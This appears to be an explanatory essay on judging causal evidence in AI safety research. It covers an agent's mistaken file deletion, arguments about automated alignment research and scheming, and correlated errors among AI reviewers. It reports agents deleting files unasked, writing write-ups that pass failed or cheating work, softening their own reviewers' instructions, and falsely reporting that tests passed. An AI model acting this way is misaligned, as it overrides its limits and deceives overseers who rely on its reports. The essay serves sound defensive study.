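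The assistant next compares the failed run with 50 healthy runs from the previous month, in which the agent did the same job without deleting anything by mistake. A warning about a slow disk looked suspicious in the failed run, but it also appears in 48 of the healthy runs, so it is unlikely to be the cause. The software had also shortened the history in 12 of the healthy runs, but the list was complete in all 12.

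The assistant then lists rival causes and what we should expect to find if each is correct. If the new tool caused the incident, the old version should return more names for the same folder. If the missing instruction caused it, restoring the instruction should make the agent ask first. If somebody planted a malicious command in a file, the agent must have read that file before 14:05. A person should add to this list before testing starts, because the assistant may stop at the first cause that seems to fit.

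Each link in the proposed chain needs its own test. On the saved copy, the old tool returns 1,340 names and the new one returns 1,000, so the update did shorten the list. The 340 missing names match the 340 deleted files exactly. The agent wrote that it was removing files "not in use", which fits the explanation, although an agent's account of its reasons is weaker evidence than the matching names. None of the files it had read contained a command.

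The company can now replay the run from 14:04 on a disposable copy, using the same version of the model. It tries all four combinations of the two suspected causes, 100 times each.

| | Incomplete list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction missing | Files deleted in 92 runs | Files deleted in 3 runs |
| Instruction restored | Files deleted in 6 runs | Files deleted in 2 runs |

The first cell repeats the conditions of the incident. If the agent had deleted the files in only a few of those runs, the replay would be missing something important, and the other cells would provide little evidence about the incident.

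Either correcting the list or restoring the instruction would probably have prevented the deletion. The probability of causation is (92 − 3) / 92, or 97%, for the incomplete list and (92 − 6) / 92, or 93%, for the missing instruction. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the deletion needed both faults, so the blame can't be divided into shares. In the earlier experiment with 1,000 tasks, the agent still had its instruction to ask first. The rates from that experiment, 6% and 2%, are the same as those in the bottom row and would have put the probability for the list at only 67%.

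If the provider has withdrawn the model or nobody saved the files, the company has to rely on general rates and the record of the run. It should say so and be less confident in its conclusion.

The final report should state its confidence in each claim separately. The company can be almost certain that the update shortened the list, because it ran both versions. If the replay matched the original conditions and a short list never makes the agent more careful, the probability that the short list caused this deletion is 97%, with a 95% interval from about 90% to 99%. The company should be less confident that fixing the tool will prevent similar incidents, since other faults could also produce an incomplete list. The missing instruction would still be dangerous in all of those cases, so the company should add it as well as fix the tool.

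## Reviewing and combining findings before relying on them

A company deciding whether to release a model must weigh many findings, including results from training experiments, interventions on model internals and incident reports. AI research assistants may have produced most of these findings. The company has to judge whether each one is sound, and then how much certainty they provide together.

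### How a safety assessment can be confidently wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that both judgements can fail without anyone noticing. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research meant to make their successors safe. That research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not themselves scheming.

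The argument starts with tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about a much more capable model, because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to find out. Checking a mathematical proof is different, because experts reliably agree on the answer. Experts have been wrong before about questions that are hard to check. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether, an idea physicists abandoned after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct themselves if a company releases a dangerous model before anybody finds the mistake.

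People also train agents by rewarding work that looks right to them, which removes the errors they notice and leaves the rest. If reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and training removes errors at the same rates, then 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones remain after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
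| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 74 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 26 | 17 |

In this invented example, the work has improved much less than the reviewers think. They find 88% fewer errors, but the number they miss has fallen by only about a third.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why an agent's errors may be harder to spot than a person's. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake or look for it. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may hurry, and future agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

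Finally, sound findings can add up to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a company initially thinks scheming is as likely as not, and each result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the theory is right and the papers are otherwise independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, which leaves a 0.1% chance of scheming. If the theory is wrong and that makes the papers worthless, the chance is still 50%. If the company is 90% sure of the theory, it should put the chance at about 5%, roughly fifty times higher than if it took the theory for granted.

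The argument shows how undetected errors could arise, but not how common they are. Many errors that current models make are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them.

### Do objective benchmarks solve the problem?

In its August 2026 study of automated researchers, Anthropic replied that it had used an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, to determine whether each method succeeded. This answers part of the argument, because an agent can't raise a fixed benchmark score by writing a persuasive report. But people still had to choose the benchmarks and decide what the scores implied about behaviour elsewhere, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of judgement.

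Benchmark results may not hold in other settings. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a news report on the April study, said in its headline that the results had vanished in production. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic itself calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Its August study also left out scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, and the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Anthropic's reply therefore supports the claim that a method raised a score much more strongly than the claim that a model is safe to release.

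In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes a middle position based on how people can check each kind of work. In some research, they only need to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts new results. In conceptual research, they can do little except think about the arguments, which has a much weaker record of producing agreement. Much alignment research is normal science, so he would automate that first and use it to improve how people check the rest. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on which forms of AI-assisted review help people find errors.

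A reader commenting on the essay's LessWrong version, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, objects that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by measures such as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only by human judgement, which may be faulty. That would make capabilities research inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

Carlsmith's plan seems sound for most of the causal claims discussed so far, since researchers can test whether a reminder reduces cheating on a given set of tasks. It is harder to trust a review method on questions that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying such methods where the answer is known, for instance by giving non-experts a problem that experts can judge. Success there would be encouraging but would not prove that the method works on questions that experts can't judge either.

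### What twenty agreeing studies are worth

Suppose n studies estimate the same effect with equal precision. Each has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent studies would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of studies:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

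Twenty studies whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9 independent studies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish.

| Correlation between errors | 5 studies | 20 studies | 100 studies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
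| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Averaging any number of studies gives at most the precision of 1 / ρ independent studies, where ρ is the correlation between the studies' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a million studies is no more precise than the average of two independent ones, because averaging reduces the errors specific to each study but not the error they share.

In an invented example, twenty agents each estimate how much a training method reduces deception, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The average estimated reduction is 3 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points, so the method appears to work. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from about −2.7 to 8.7 points, so the method might have no effect or might increase deception.

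Agreement between studies does not reveal an error they share. The error moves every estimate in the same direction, so the estimates lie closer together than independent ones would. To measure how correlated the studies' errors are, researchers need questions with known answers. Without such questions, they have to list what the studies share, such as the model that ran them, the code, the benchmark, the scorer and the assumptions. The list may be incomplete, and a new capability can make many studies fail at once. For example, if the next model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable.

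The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. Harm occurs in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if the safeguards always fail together. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would make the total risk at least 1%.

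### Combining methods with different biases

Epidemiologists reduce shared error through triangulation, ideally by combining methods whose likely biases point in opposite directions.

Researchers could use two kinds of study to test whether smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight. A study that compares smokers with non-smokers may exaggerate the effect, because smokers are poorer on average and poverty can also lower birth weight. A trial that randomly offers some pregnant smokers help with quitting avoids this confounding. But many of those offered help will keep smoking, so the difference between the groups will understate the effect of smoking. If both studies find lower birth weights in the group that smokes more, neither bias can explain the agreement. The researchers should write down the expected direction of each bias before they see the results, because it is easy to invent a convenient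 one afterwards.

A hypothetical company wants to know whether training its coding agent on honest answers reduces false progress reports, such as claims that tests passed when they failed. The company combines three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Result | Most likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Training experiment: 16 models trained on honest answers and 16 given sham training | False reports on test tasks are 7% with the honest answers and 12% with the sham | Overstates the benefit, if the training works mainly on tasks that look like tests |
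| Internal intervention: removing a pattern of activity that the training strengthened | False reports on saved customer tasks rise by 3 points | Understates the pattern's role, if other components compensate |
| Deployment data: teams that received the new model in March and teams still using the old one | False reports fall by 2 points more among the March teams | Understates the benefit, if those teams also began giving the agent harder work |

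The training experiment and the deployment data both estimate the effect of the training. If the company is right about the direction of each bias, the benefit in real use probably lies between 2 and 5 points, before allowing for chance. The internal intervention instead tests whether something the training changed inside the model affects its reports. Its result makes it less likely that the fall among the March teams came only from a change in how customers worked.

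The three findings would still share an error if the same AI judge had labelled every report. Training might teach the agent to write false reports in a style the judge accepts, and false reports would then seem to become less common in both the tests and the deployment data. To avoid this, the company could have staff label the test reports and use a program to compare customer reports with the test logs.

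If the deployment data had shown no fall, the company should not have averaged that result with the other two. Either the training does not work outside tests, or harder work hid its effect. Randomly choosing which teams get the new model would distinguish these explanations.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Companies will probably use AI to review much of this work. Researchers test AI reviewers by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the reviewers find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used astrophysics and machine learning papers. None of these studies included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

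| Papers | Best single reviewer | Errors it caught | All reviewers or models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 93% |
| Eight fields | OpenAIReview, running GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| Astrophysics | Skepthical, which combines several models | 70.6% | Not reported |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% | Not reported |

The best reviewer in the study by Nguyen and colleagues did especially well on errors in experimental design and analysis, such as reversed causality, p-hacking and misread results. It caught 85.2% of them, while Reviewer3, a commercial system, caught 35.4%. The 85.2% figure may be too high, because a language model wrote the planted errors and may have tended to produce mistakes that other language models notice. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best reviewer, built on a small model, found only 27% of the errors in a test of 115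 papers that each contained one logical error. Wrong reasoning about the direction of causation was among the main reasons it missed the rest.

The clearest weakness is in detecting omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were pieces of information he had deleted. From one paper he removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No reviewer asked whether there were unreported measures. This gap is serious for causal claims, where the worst fault may be a missing control group or nineteen unreported analyses. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for missing controls.

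When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request with detailed instructions, Claude Code's detection rate on the astrophysics papers rose from 28.8% to 61.0%, and it began writing programs to check the numbers. It never retrieved a cited paper, though it could have. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code.

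AI reviewers also raise false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 92.3% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. But GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were more often important, and about a quarter of the criticisms from the study's three AI reviewers were ones no human reviewer had raised.

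Reviewing a report written to impress is different from finding a planted error. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models' write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that failed work had succeeded, and runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer than honest ones. Reviewers missed more cheating when they weren't told what kind to look for. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews.

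A person should therefore write the reviewer's instructions and give it the code, data and logs before showing it the write-up. The instructions should list everything a causal claim needs, including the control group and the log of every analysis, so that anything missing is easy to notice. The company can also plant errors in its own old reports to learn which kinds its reviewers miss.

### Does a reviewer from another model family help?

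Different models often find different problems. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, while pooling findings from different systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. If even one reviewer raises a problem, a person can then check it.

Approval from several AI systems is weaker evidence than it would be if they missed errors independently, because they tend to miss the same ones. If the eleven systems in that test had missed errors independently, about one error in 6,500 would have got past all of them. Instead, seven in 100 did.

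Studies of AI judges, which choose between answers instead of searching for errors, also find strongly correlated mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Kohli found that nine judges from seven families were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimates that a panel of 32 is worth about two independent votes.

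The evidence on whether using different model families reduces the correlation is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Among the strongest judges tested by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation was 0.40 for models from the same provider and 0.42 for models from different providers. Errors of strong and weak judges correlated at only 0.07, and adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the panel's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the 400 pairs. The three strong judges from different companies scored 93.3% without the others. On a second set of questions, about safety, adding the weak judges raised accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three strong judges.

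There is still a reason to avoid having a model's work reviewed by another model from the same family. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models used as judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

A second approval may add little if both reviewers miss the same flaws. Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 findings contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer flags 70% of the flawed findings and 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer passes 72 findings, of which 9, or one in eight, are flawed. An equally good and fully independent second reviewer would reduce that share to about one in 22. If the second reviewer misses the same flaws, the share will remain at least one in eight.

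### Four grades of finding

A company can limit the damage from undetected errors by deciding in advance which actions each kind of evidence can justify. The following scale has four grades.

| Grade | Evidence required | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | An agent's explanation, a pattern found by exploring data, or any result that nobody has checked | Choose what to test next, and take cheap precautions that are easy to reverse |
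| Supported association | A checked account of how cases got the treatment, a plan fixed in advance, adjustment for the likely confounders and a negative control | Monitor the risk more closely, or add a safeguard that does little harm if it fails |
| Effect shown by intervention | A randomised or otherwise controlled comparison with enough runs, a verdict rule fixed in advance and a serious attempt to refute the claim | Adopt the method in the system tested, while keeping the existing safeguards |
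| Effect replicated independently | A second team repeats the intervention with its own code, tasks and scorer | Use the effect as one part of the case for releasing a model or removing another safeguard |

Each grade applies to one exact claim. "The reminder reduces cheating on these 2,000 tasks" might reach the third grade while "it works by making the agent run more tests" is still a hypothesis. More findings of the same kind do not raise the grade, so twenty adjusted analyses of one log still establish only a supported association.

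A replication has to be designed independently of the original study. A second agent that reruns the first agent's code confirms that the code runs but repeats any mistake in the design. A better replication would use a different analysis model and scorer, and the second team would write its plan before reading the first team's report.

Sometimes nobody can intervene, such as when studying the effects of smoking over thirty years or an incident involving a model the provider has withdrawn. In these cases, agreement between methods with opposing biases may justify a decision that would normally need the third grade, provided the company says it is making an exception.

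A grade also applies only to the model version that was tested. When the developer releases a new version, a replicated effect is only a hypothesis about that version until someone repeats the main test.

Before relying on several findings together, a reader should list the assumptions the findings share and recalculate the overall risk supposing each assumption is false. For the ten papers on scheming, the risk rises from 0.1% to 50% if the theory they share is false, so the company would learn more by testing that theory than by commissioning an eleventh paper that assumes it.
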